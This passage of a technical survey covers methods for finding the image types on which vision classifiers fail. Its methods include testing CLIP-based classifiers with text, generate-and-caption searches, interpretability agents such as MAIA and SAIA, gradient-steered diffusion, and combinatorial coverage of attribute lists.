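Here $c_\perp$ is constant and orthogonal to the differences between images, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that differs from pair to pair. Averaged over random groups of 100 COCO pairs, the gap had length 0.83 and its direction hardly changed. If the noise is roughly orthogonal to the constant part, its length in a single pair is about $\sqrt{1.18^2-0.83^2}\approx0.84$, about the same as the constant part. Subtracting the means removes $c_\perp$ but leaves $\varepsilon$, and the trained weights may well respond to it. One sentence is therefore a poor substitute for one photograph, and it is much safer to compare averages over many sentences and many photographs.

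*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* explains why training leaves a constant gap by starting from an untrained CLIP, in which 25 of the 512 dimensions hold 99% of the variation among images and 230 hold 99% of the variation among texts. In at least 257 dimensions, both are practically constant, but at different values. Training does not move the vectors along those dimensions, so the difference remains. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, reject part of this account, because in their simulations a gap remains even when the vectors initially vary equally in all directions. They prove that if images and texts start as two tight, well-separated clusters, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. Under an assumption about the later stages of training, every pair then ends up with the same gap, orthogonal to both clusters. This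 is good support for the conditions, but it describes training run to completion, and the cosine of 0.70 suggests that real models stop well short of that.

More recent measurements are mixed. Sharma and Saxena (*One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, 2026) examined CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, in 23 combinations of network and dataset. A single direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. But after they subtracted the average image from the images and the average text from the texts, the two groups were still distinguishable in 21 of the 23 cases, so aligning the groups' centres does not make the groups alike.

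They also tested zero-shot classification, which uses the text vectors of the class names as weights. Removing the images' average offset along the gap direction changed 27% of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. The text weights had not become orthogonal to the gap through training on images. The proposition therefore applies to classifiers trained in a certain way, not to every classifier that uses CLIP vectors.

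Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, broke the vectors of four models into thousands of learned directions, or "concepts". Most of the heavily used concepts were active only for images or only for texts, yet many of the concepts were almost orthogonal to the directions that separate images from texts. This is possible because a concept counts as active only if its score passes a threshold, which one type of input may pass more often. The result is a concern for tests that replace images with text, but less so for a linear classifier than for one with hidden layers, because a linear classifier has no such threshold.

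The fit may also be worst for rare slices, which are the main reason for testing with text. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) cites evidence that CLIP's performance varies considerably between concepts, particularly rare ones.

### Agreement between photographs and captions

To test the transfer directly, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to decide which of COCO's 80 kinds of object an image contains, then gave it the captions instead. The classifier's decisions on a photograph and its caption agreed 96.4% of the time, but even a classifier with random weights reached 86.4%. The trained classifier's decisions differed on about 2.9 of the 80 kinds of object per picture, compared with about 10.8 for the random one.

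The macro F1 score, which balances missed objects against wrongly reported ones and averages over the 80 kinds, fell from 0.68 on photographs to 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the means raised it to 0.62 and the agreement to 98.4%. If the proposition had applied exactly, the subtraction would have changed nothing, so the improvement suggests that the trained weights still responded to the gap. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the captions rather than the geometry, because people who caption a photograph don't list every object in it. Before the subtraction, a classifier with a hidden layer did slightly better than the linear one, with 97.9% agreement, although the proof doesn't cover it.

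On ImageNet, the linear classifier scored 70.9% on photographs and 85.2% on sentences built from the class names. A sentence such as "a photo of a minivan" names the class, with no clutter or awkward angle to obscure it. Accuracy on text is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on photographs, but a tester can hope that the sentences the classifier gets wrong most often describe the kinds of photographs it also gets wrong most often.

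### Predicting which slices fail

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with planted weaknesses. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading. For FairFace, which contains portraits to classify by gender, they sampled the training data to match the population of Montana, so only 0.3% of the people were Black. For dSpritesV, which contains simple coloured shapes, they trained only on orange triangles and green squares. They then wrote a sentence for each combination of attributes, such as each of 200 bird species in each of four places, and put it into 80 standard phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of" and "a drawing of". For comparison, they also tested the classifier on images of the same combinations generated by Stable Diffusion.

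The table gives the Pearson correlation, over all slices, between the predicted performance and the performance on the dataset's own images.

| Basis of the prediction | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generated image per slice | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 20 generated images per slice | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1 text per slice, scored right or wrong | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The same, scored by the probability of the correct label | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
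| The same, with attributes in a fluent phrase | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| The same, averaged over 80 phrasings | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The final version did better than the generated images on all three datasets. Based on its squared correlations, the text predictions account for roughly half of the variation between slices (46%, 52% and 63%). They are useful for choosing which slices to check first, but not for concluding that a slice is safe.

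The largest single improvement came from changing the wording. On FairFace, replacing a comma-separated list of age, race and gender with "a photo of a" and the same words in natural order raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.70. Someone with no photographs of the slices can't measure this correlation, so they can't tell a good phrasing from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues used the phrasings of CLIP's developers, which is a sensible default, but Chowers and colleagues note that changing the caption template can reduce the accuracy of models of this type by more than 6%.

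The comparison with generated images also depends on the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, which drew one bird with lobster claws for a head and produced Moscow's Red Square when asked for a red square. Using 20 images instead of one raised the correlation on every dataset, so more images might have raised it further. A current generator could well reverse the result, although text would still take far less compute.

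For individual slices, the predictions ranged from excellent to badly wrong:

| Slice | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | 99.5% |

Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles among the correctly identified failures because pink never occurred in training, but in their own measurement the classifier got almost all pink triangles right. One possible reason is that pink and red look more like orange than like green, so colour alone would lead the classifier to answer "triangle" for such images, while the words "pink" and "red" don't have the same effect. An attribute's absence from the training data is a reason to test it, but it isn't evidence that the classifier fails on it. The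 correlation for dSpritesV was still the highest of the three, which is possible because a correlation can be high even when the predictions for some slices are off by 40 or 50 points.

The failures were planted and the attributes came from the datasets' own annotations, so these experiments test whether text can recover known failures. They don't show how many false alarms the method would raise across a long list of unchecked attributes. The method did recover failures on kinds of image missing from the training data, which Domino could not do when run on validation images with the same mix as the training data. Further training on sentences about waterbirds on land also raised the accuracy on photographs of them from 32% to 56%.

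### Measuring the influence of one attribute

Text also makes it cheap to ask how much a single attribute, such as "ocean", affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Let $p_c(B)$ be the average probability of class $c$ for sentences that mention the attributes in a set $B$. With $n$ attributes, there are $n!$ orders in which to add them one by one. If $B_\pi$ is the set of attributes that come before $a$ in the order $\pi$, the influence of $a$ is

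$$s_c(a)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl[\,p_c\bigl(B_\pi\cup\{a\}\bigr)-p_c\bigl(B_\pi\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This is the average change in the probability when $a$ is added to the attributes already mentioned. Suppose there are only two attributes, "ocean" and "duck", and the probability of "waterbird" is 0.5 with neither, 0.8 with "ocean", 0.7 with "duck" and 0.9 with both. Adding "ocean" raises the probability by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes after "duck", so its influence is 0.25. With photographs, the same calculation would require annotated images of every combination.

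In the Waterbirds experiment, "ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average and "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19, although the place should not affect the prediction. For the coloured shapes, "orange" raised the probability of "triangle" by 0.37, "green" lowered it by 0.33 and "pink" lowered it by 0.12. Zhang and colleagues find the figure for pink especially interesting because the training data had no pink shapes. But the figure depends on the same text vectors that wrongly predicted failure on pink triangles, so it is probably a poor guide to how the classifier treats pink images.

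### What a text vector can lose

A sentence that is clear to a reader can still produce a misleading vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP tends to treat a text as an unordered collection of words when matching it to an image, so it may confuse "an orange square beside a green triangle" with "a green square beside an orange triangle". The text vectors do preserve such distinctions among themselves, so the fault is in how they match the image vectors. The paper addresses this with a learned linear transformation of the text vectors, which also reduced the distance between the average image and the average text on three of four datasets and slightly increased it on the fourth. For a text-only test, sentences about one object and its background are safer than sentences about two objects with different attributes.

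Negation is another weak point. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, observe that CLIP's text network often ignores negations and gives some words too much weight. To find photographs of skis without snow or people, they therefore encode "skis", "snow" and "human" separately and require a high similarity to the first and a low similarity to the others. This method can't be used to test a classifier, which takes only one vector at a time. Hypotheses about something missing, such as LADDER's X-rays without chest tubes, are therefore hard to test, because the vector for "without a chest tube" may be close to the one for "with a chest tube". Leaving the attribute out of the text, as the Shapley calculation does, isn't equivalent to negating it, since "a photo of a duck" could still describe a duck on the ocean.

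### Classifiers outside the joint space

The main restriction is that the tested model must be built on CLIP or a similar model, and most image classifiers are not. No text network shares their internal vector space, so testing them with text requires a translation between that space and a text network's.

Moayeri and colleagues found that a simple translation often suffices. They pass ImageNet's training images through both the other model and CLIP, and fit an affine map (a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$) that predicts CLIP's image vector from the other model's vector $f(x)$:

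$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{x}\lVert W^{\top}f(x)+b-f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The map needs images but no labels, and it makes the other model's vectors comparable with text. With this map, some models trained entirely without labels sorted ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, using only the categories' names. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe in words the features behind a classifier's decision.

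This translation maps the tested model's internal vectors into CLIP's space, which lets researchers examine what those vectors contain. Finding out how the tested model's own final layer would respond to a sentence requires mapping the text vector in the opposite direction, from CLIP to the tested model. Moayeri and colleagues tried this and found it less effective, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than those of most models they studied, and a linear map can't restore information that the smaller vector lacks.

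Jiang and colleagues take this harder direction by training a small neural network, the adapter, on unlabelled images. It converts CLIP's image vector into the internal vector of the tested model, in their case a ResNet-18. To test the ResNet with text, they pass a sentence's CLIP vector through the adapter and then through the ResNet's final layer. A language model, Llama 2, writes descriptions, and a keyword program extracts from them the attributes to test. The method requires access to the tested model's internal vectors and final layer, although they present it as suitable for any model.

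To check the adapter, they compared the accuracy predicted from text with the ResNet's accuracy on photographs, group by group. With a linear map, the two differed by an average of 40 points on Waterbirds, 29 on CelebA (celebrity portraits, classified by hair colour) and 65 on NICO++ (animals, plants and vehicles in various surroundings). The best adapters reduced these differences to 5, 4 and 18 points. The remaining errors on Waterbirds and CelebA are small compared with the weakness they were looking for, since the ResNet's accuracy on its worst group was 40% and 36% respectively. On NICO++, the ResNet scored 87% in familiar surroundings and 75% in unfamiliar ones, so the 18-point prediction error was larger than the 12-point drop in accuracy. The best settings also varied by dataset. CelebA needed two hidden layers and mean subtraction, while the other two did better with one hidden layer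 and no subtraction. Choosing between these settings requires photographs with group labels, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the attributes they found picked out the planted groups. They used each attribute to retrieve ten photographs and counted how many came from the planted group. The best match averaged 95% on Waterbirds, 100% on CelebA and 56% on NICO++, close to the results of FACTS, which studies errors on labelled images. Text had an advantage when they removed the rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, from the validation photographs. Domino's score on Waterbirds then fell from 100% to 75%, where chance is 50%, while the text method's score stayed at 95%. But this score counts only the best match among 36 attributes per class. Some of the others were incomprehensible and had to be filtered out by hand, and for some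 that supposedly caused errors, the classifier's accuracy on matching photographs was not low.

A joint space may turn out to be unnecessary. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, studied 19 ImageNet classifiers trained without text. For each word, they computed the internal vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce it. They then used some class names to fit a rotation that maps these vectors into a classifier's internal space, and tested it on 120 others. Adding a word's rotated vector to the classifier's internal vectors for a photograph raised the odds of the named class relative to the other classes about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector for that class. The experiment did not search for failures, and it still started from photographs. About two thirds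 of the increase also went to closely related classes, and slices that differ in a single attribute would need a much finer match.

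## Open-ended search: generate, describe the errors, generate again

A text-to-image generator lets researchers look for failures without a labelled dataset. The prompt names the object, so each generated picture comes with a label, and only cost limits the number of pictures. Wiles and colleagues generate pictures of a class, have a captioning model describe the ones the tested model gets wrong, and use the descriptions as prompts for more pictures. They call the search open-ended because nobody has to list attributes in advance.

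### From plain flies to flies on flowers

A program writes a simple first prompt from the class name and a broader term in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. For the class "fly", the prompt is "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The words "realistic photograph" make the generator less likely to produce drawings and paintings.

Wiles and colleagues count a prediction as an error only if none of the tested model's top three labels is the true class or shares its parent in WordNet. A crayfish labelled "American lobster" is therefore acceptable, but one whose top three labels are "chain-link fence", "honeycomb" and "window screen" is an error. Without this rule, the search would mostly turn up confusions between similar species. The ResNet-50's baseline failure rate on flies, measured this way, is 0.48%.

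They then group the errors by predicted label, so flies mistaken for bees go together, and can split each group further by visual similarity. This clustering is optional and mainly saves work by letting one caption describe many pictures. A bad cluster may hide a failure, but it can't create a false one, because every caption is still tested on new pictures.

The captioning model has to continue the original prompt, so the true class always stays in the caption. When the tested model mistook a fly for a bee, the captioning model added four short sentences, one of which put the fly on a yellow flower. The generator makes new pictures from this caption. If the tested model's error rate on them is clearly above the baseline failure rate, the rule-based step shortens the caption. For flies, it left only "it is on a flower".

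That addition raised the overall error rate from 0.48% to 4.11% and the rate of "bee" answers from 0.0014% to 0.72%. Wiles and colleagues picked this class and two others at random and chose the wrong labels by hand.

| Class and wrong label | Words added to the prompt | Errors of any kind | Errors towards the wrong label | Increase towards the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | the background is green | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% | 14 times |
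| Fly, "bee" | it is on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 497 times |
| Crayfish, "chain-link fence" | it is in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 3,721 times |

The rise in errors of any kind is more useful to a developer than the last column, though the last column is the most striking. "Bee" accounts for only about a fifth of the additional errors on flies, so the flower leads to other wrong labels too. Even against a green background, the classifier labeled only about one Persian cat in 31,000 a snow leopard, while cat errors of any kind rose sixfold. At least with the plain prompt, most of the cat errors were confusions with a lynx.

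Two larger-scale checks support the finding about flies. In ten repeated runs with new pictures, the model never answered "bee" for pictures made with the plain prompt, but did so for an average of 0.58% of those made with the flower prompt. Two vision transformers, a newer type of network, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Adding the flower made a "bee" answer 114 times as likely for one and 13.5 times as likely for the other. The second mislabelled only 27 in a million flies on flowers as bees.

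Wiles and colleagues list 36 further confusions, such as jeeps parked in snow misclassified as snowploughs (0.30% → 17.86%) and flying robins misclassified as hummingbirds (0.0032% → 7.35%). Many of the highest rates are imprecise. 17.86%, 13.89% and 41.67% equal 5/28, 5/36 and 5/12, which suggests that counting stopped after five errors. With so few errors, the true rate could easily be half or twice the reported one.

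### Fifteen million pictures for six rates

To estimate each wrong-label rate in the table, Wiles and colleagues generated pictures until 20 had received that label, which takes about $20/p$ pictures if the label has probability $p$. They needed 2,800 pictures of flies on flowers, 1.4 million of plain flies and 9.1 million of plain Persian cats. The six rates together took about 15.4 million pictures. Because each rate is estimated from 20 errors, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22% of its value, so it is safer to read "497 times" as "several hundred times".

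Nearly all of this work goes into measuring how rarely the model makes one particular mistake under the plain prompt. Collecting 20 errors of any kind would take only about 4,200 images of flies from the plain prompt and 490 images of flies on flowers.

Starting from ready-made failure hypotheses also reduces the computation needed. Wiles and colleagues started from captions of ImageNet-A photographs, generated up to 1,000 pictures per caption, and kept a limited number of the misclassified ones. They collected 12,332 pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified and 9,536 that a vision transformer misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, also misclassified 78% of the first set, so most of those errors were not specific to one training run. Wiles and colleagues still estimated that finding a single failure takes hundreds to thousands of calls to the generator and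 the tested model.

### Cats in snow and blue crayfish

The automatic search singled out a green background as the reason the model misclassified Persian cats as snow leopards. Wiles and colleagues then tried their own prompt, "it is walking in the snow", and the rate of "snow leopard" predictions rose to 0.016%, five times the rate for the green background. The overall error rate rose from 0.64% to 8.15%. The search had missed this more serious failure, even though snow is an obvious condition to test.

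The likely reason is that the generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless asked to. A slice can reach the captioning step only if it appears among the first errors. Suppose a share $q$ of the plain pictures belongs to the slice, the error rate there is $e$ and the baseline failure rate is $b$. Among $n$ errors, the expected number from the slice is

$$n\,\frac{q\,e}{b}$$

For cats in snow, this is $20\times q\times 0.016/0.00022\approx1{,}450\,q$. If fewer than one in 1,450 plain pictures shows snow, the expected number of snowy cats among the 20 errors is below one, and the captioner will probably get none. The search therefore favours slices that the generator produces often, even when the tested model does far worse on others.

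Crayfish show the opposite distortion. By one estimate, about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues counted nine blue ones among 100 generated pictures. A weakness on blue crayfish would turn up about 900 times as often in the search as in nature.

The plain pictures are also too easy. On ImageNet's own test photographs, the ResNet-50's error rates for Persian cats, flies and crayfish were 16%, 8% and 18%, compared with less than 1% on the generated pictures. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the generator tends to produce typical views. Some of the few errors on generated pictures may be the generator's fault, since it sometimes draws the wrong object. Comparing the error rates for two prompts is therefore more reliable than using either rate alone, but the comparison can still mislead if one prompt produces more faulty pictures.

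Wiles and colleagues suggest either writing better prompts by hand, which requires expert knowledge, or searching for prompts more actively than random sampling does. One way to search more actively is to use an agent, a language model that can run programs and choose its next step based on the results.

### Agents that choose the next experiment

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. MAIA writes short Python programs that send pictures to the tested model and return its scores. It can retrieve the 15 highest-scoring photographs in ImageNet's validation set, generate pictures from prompts and edit existing ones. If a classifier scores highly on bow ties, for example, MAIA can replace the tie with a plain shirt and check whether the score falls. It can also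 ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, what a set of pictures has in common. This is a precaution against confirmation bias, the tendency to read new results as support for the current hypothesis.

Most of the evaluation tested MAIA's descriptions of single neurons rather than its search for failures. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew, such as one that responded to a dog only if there was a leash. Human judges who compared descriptions with the correct answer preferred MAIA's to those of human experts in 53% of comparisons and to those of MILAN in 73%. MILAN is an older program that describes the photographs a neuron responds to most strongly, without running experiments. MAIA did worse when it could use only photographs or only generated pictures. A better image generator improved its results, so its tools partly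 limited its performance.

MAIA's search for failures was much more preliminary. For several ImageNet classes, it looked for settings in which a ResNet-152 gave the correct class a lower probability, but it found only broad categories, and for flagpoles the scores were uniform. A more measurable test used a network that had learned to recognise four dog breeds partly by their backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs themselves. A classifier retrained on those 22 reached 83.7% accuracy on pictures with new backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 neurons chosen at random. MAIA could therefore tell many misleading cues from genuine ones without examples of dogs against the new backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues still found that it needed human supervision, because it drew conclusions from small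 samples and remained prone to confirmation bias.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a test that the agent's conclusion must pass. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and first experiments much as MAIA does. In one example, it concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote ten prompts for teddy bears in such settings and ten for teddy bears elsewhere. If the average scores on the two sets of pictures are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. Here, the high scores went with children playing with the bear, whether or not they were in a classroom, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. It usually stopped after two to four rounds, and a full run of ten rounds cost about $3.

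To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial recognition models, each designed to depend on a particular attribute. The attributes are of 18 kinds, including colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute and lowers the detector's score if the attribute is missing. For example, a bird detector that depends on beaches gives a bird in a city a lower score than a bird on a beach.

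SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better after each round and eventually did so better than MAIA's, even though MAIA had the same tools and language model. But this measure is much like the test SAIA uses to revise its hypotheses, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. As a more independent check, GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the correct answers. For strong dependences, it chose SAIA's over each of three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference. One alternative was the best of ten separate MAIA runs, so the advantage did not come merely from trying more often.

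Li and colleagues made ten more models that depend on two attributes. Five respond fully only if both are present, and SAIA found both attributes in four of them. For one that responds to wooden benches on a beach, it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which mixes the real attributes with things that often accompany them. The other five models need only one of the two attributes, and SAIA found both in just one case. In three it found neither, so Li and colleagues' suggestion that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute explains little of its difficulty with these either-or models. MAIA never found both attributes in either group. Difficulty with either-or models is a serious weakness for failure search, since a model that fails on cats in snow and also on cats in the dark has the same structure.

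The generator's biases affect agents as well. Li and colleagues tested SAIA on a tie detector that depends on the person being a man, replacing "a person" with "a man" in the prompts for anywhere from none to all of the pictures. SAIA found the dependence every time but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, presumably because it then had few women for comparison. In another test, they replaced half of the prompts with empty text, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. An agent can thus correct for some faults that a fixed procedure would miss, but a 20% miss rate is high when half the pictures are unrelated to the experiment.

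SAIA's instructions also narrow the search. They state that the classifier has biases and suggest looking at context, demographics, lighting and viewpoint, several of which are also categories in the benchmark. Since all 130 models had a planted dependence, the benchmark can't measure how often SAIA reports a dependence that doesn't exist. SAIA did worse when the dependence contradicted a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's prior associations interfered.

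According to SAIA, which Li and colleagues applied to widely used models, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. These are dependences rather than failures under the definition, because a lower score need not produce a wrong answer. The teacher example is also ambiguous, since a person photographed against a blank wall may be a teacher even if nothing in the picture shows it. A pedestrian away from a crossing is still plainly a pedestrian, so it is worth properly measuring how often YOLOv8 misses them there.

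Work in 2026 has extended the same loop to related tasks. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA with smaller, locally run models to name the visual concepts inside a network. It tells the agent to use only one to three prompts or edits per experiment and to conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies the approach to features of language models and keeps a record of the tests behind each hypothesis. Such a record would be just as valuable for vision models, because others could see how many hypotheses the agent tried before reporting one.

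### Steering the generator with gradients

The methods so far treat the tested model as a black box that takes pictures and returns labels or scores. Someone with access to the model's weights can instead calculate how to change a picture so that the model fails. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) does this through the image generator, so that each change produces another plausible picture rather than a pattern of altered pixels.

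They use a version of Stable Diffusion in which all the randomness lies in the initial noise $z_T$. The picture is then a fixed function of that noise, the text vectors $C_t$ used at each step and the vectors $\varnothing_t$ that stand for an empty prompt:

$$x=\mathcal D\bigl(z_0(z_T,(C_t),(\varnothing_t))\bigr)$$

Here $z_0$ is the result of removing the noise and $\mathcal D$ converts it into pixels. Because every step is differentiable, a program can trace the effect of each input on the tested model's answer and adjust the inputs accordingly. To find failures, Augustin and colleagues compare two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and look for pictures that maximise

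$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability a classifier gives to class $y$. Maximising $p_f$ alone would tend to produce typical examples of the class, whereas disagreement leads to unusual pictures on which at least one classifier is probably wrong.

The search starts with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, and makes 15 adjustments. Each adjustment requires a full run of 25 denoising steps and a backward pass through them, so one steered picture takes as much computation as several dozen ordinary ones. That is a lot if errors are common, but little compared with the roughly 70,000 ordinary pictures of flies that Wiles and colleagues needed for each one classified as a bee.

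Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP, used as a classifier without further training, with a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet. CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone arch bridges "steel arch bridge", a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a bar in outer space "space bar". In each case, it apparently matched parts of the class name rather than the object it names. The search found these scenes without anyone proposing them, and a list of attributes is unlikely to have included a bar in outer space. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer led to the same errors. Because the search maximises the difference between two classifiers, it is likely to miss weaknesses they share.

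*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) takes a different approach, which requires access to the model's internals. It traces the concepts that feed into a class inside a vision transformer and picks out those that the model relies on but that rarely occur with the class in unbiased images. The method needs no human annotation, and its examples include freight cars and hummingbirds.

Steering removes three things that Wiles and colleagues' procedure provides. The true label is no longer certain, because the optimisation may turn a waffle iron into a waffle, so a person has to look at the picture to decide which classifier is right. The description is also lost, since the adjusted text vectors need not correspond to any sentence. Finally, the pictures no longer give an error rate, because the program made them to be misclassified. If the model misclassifies 90 out of 100, that measures the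 strength of the optimisation, not how often the model fails on pictures of that kind.

The method also resembles the one Szegedy and colleagues used to find pixel perturbations, so it could fool the classifier in the same way. Augustin and colleagues argue that the generator helps prevent this, since diffusion models can even remove such perturbations from pictures. They also calculate each adjustment from 16 random crops with added noise, so a change has to affect the classifier in many slightly different versions of the picture. This makes meaningless perturbations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

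The remedy is to describe what a person sees in the steered picture and test that description on pictures that nobody optimised. The bridge error also appeared in ImageNet's validation photographs, where CLIP labelled 14% of viaducts "steel arch bridge".

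## Searching a fixed list of attribute combinations

Wiles and colleagues' automatic search missed cats in snow, probably because the generator rarely produced them unless prompted. A researcher can avoid this by listing the conditions that matter, including snow, and prompting for each one. Engineers in automated driving already list the conditions a vehicle must handle, called its operational design domain. Metzen and colleagues turn such a list into prompts and search it with a procedure called PromptAttack.

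### From a list to prompts

Choosing one value for every attribute in a design domain gives the description of a slice. For minivans, Metzen and colleagues used this domain:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | centre, side, front, rear | 4 |
| Size | unspecified, small, large, huge | 4 |
| Colour | unspecified, or one of 12 colours | 13 |
| Weather | unspecified, rainy, snowy, lightning, foggy, sunny | 6 |
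| Background | unspecified, or one of 14 surroundings such as forest, street or people | 15 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 descriptions. At 16 images each, testing them all takes 299,520 images. Adding another attribute with five values would raise that to about 1.5 million.

A prompt template turns each combination into a sentence. The template here was "{viewpoint} view of {size} {color} (minivan:1.5) in front of {weather} {background}". The 1.5 gives extra weight to the word "minivan", so the generator draws a minivan more reliably. An unspecified value leaves its slot empty or neutral, which keeps the prompt simple when an attribute is irrelevant. Unspecified values also make the slices overlap, since a minivan of unspecified colour may be orange. Only 7,560 of the 18,720 descriptions give a specific value for all five attributes.

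Some attribute values don't produce the intended images. The generator usually rendered "lightning" as good lighting, so those images show bright scenes rather than storms. Some combinations are also contradictory, such as sunshine at night or snow inside a house. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) removed such cases from its 1,344 descriptions of dogs, which left 1,032.

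### Covering every pair or triple

Software testers face the same explosion of combinations when a program has many settings. They use *combinatorial testing*, which covers every combination of a few settings instead of every complete combination. In an $n$-way test set, for any $n$ attributes, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test.

Suppose there are only three attributes with two values each, which gives eight complete combinations. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

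| Test | Viewpoint | Colour | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | front | white | sunny |
| 2 | front | orange | snowy |
| 3 | rear | white | snowy |
| 4 | rear | orange | sunny |

To build the table by hand, we list the four pairs of viewpoint and colour, then choose the weather so that each viewpoint and each colour occurs with both sun and snow. If test 1 is sunny, test 2 must be snowy because it has the same viewpoint, and test 3 must be snowy because it has the same colour. Test 4 must then be sunny. The table contains every pair but only half of the triples. It omits, for example, an orange minivan seen from the rear in snow.

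Such a table is a covering array. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, contrasts it with the orthogonal arrays used in classical experiments, in which every combination must occur equally often. Covering arrays are never larger than orthogonal arrays and, unlike them, exist for every list of attributes. Finding the smallest covering array is computationally hard, so according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, practical tools produce a nearly minimal one. These tools can also leave out forbidden combinations.

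Three-way coverage of the minivan domain requires at least 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 tests, because every combination of colour, weather and background needs its own test. Metzen and colleagues used 1,230, which is close to the minimum and only 6.6% of the domain.

The case for testing combinations of at most three attributes comes from ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value, such as an overlong file name, triggered roughly 40% of the failures in a web server. Two interacting parameters triggered another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Image classifiers may not follow this pattern. A program also tends to fail every time the triggering settings occur together, whereas a classifier may fail on a quarter of the images with a given combination, or only when a fourth attribute doesn't make the image easier to classify.

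NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the coverage of larger combinations for any set of tests, including sets not designed for coverage. The minivan domain has 4,680 combinations of viewpoint, colour, weather and background, and 1,230 tests can include at most 26% of them. The search could therefore easily miss a failure that requires four particular values.

### Orange minivans in the snow

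Metzen and colleagues generated 16 images for each of the 1,230 descriptions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose 16 because more images made little difference in a test with planted errors. Five ImageNet classifiers then labelled the images. One set of images can serve to look for many confusions at once, since each classifier returns a probability for every class. They ranked the descriptions by the median probability of a wrong label, and found these descriptions to be the most likely to produce the answer "snowplow":

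| Classifier | Description of the minivan | Median probability of "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.32 |
| ViT-L/32 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.28 |
| ResNet50 | centre view, large, black, snowy street | 0.19 |
| ConvNeXt-B | front view, huge, purple, snowy field | 0.13 |

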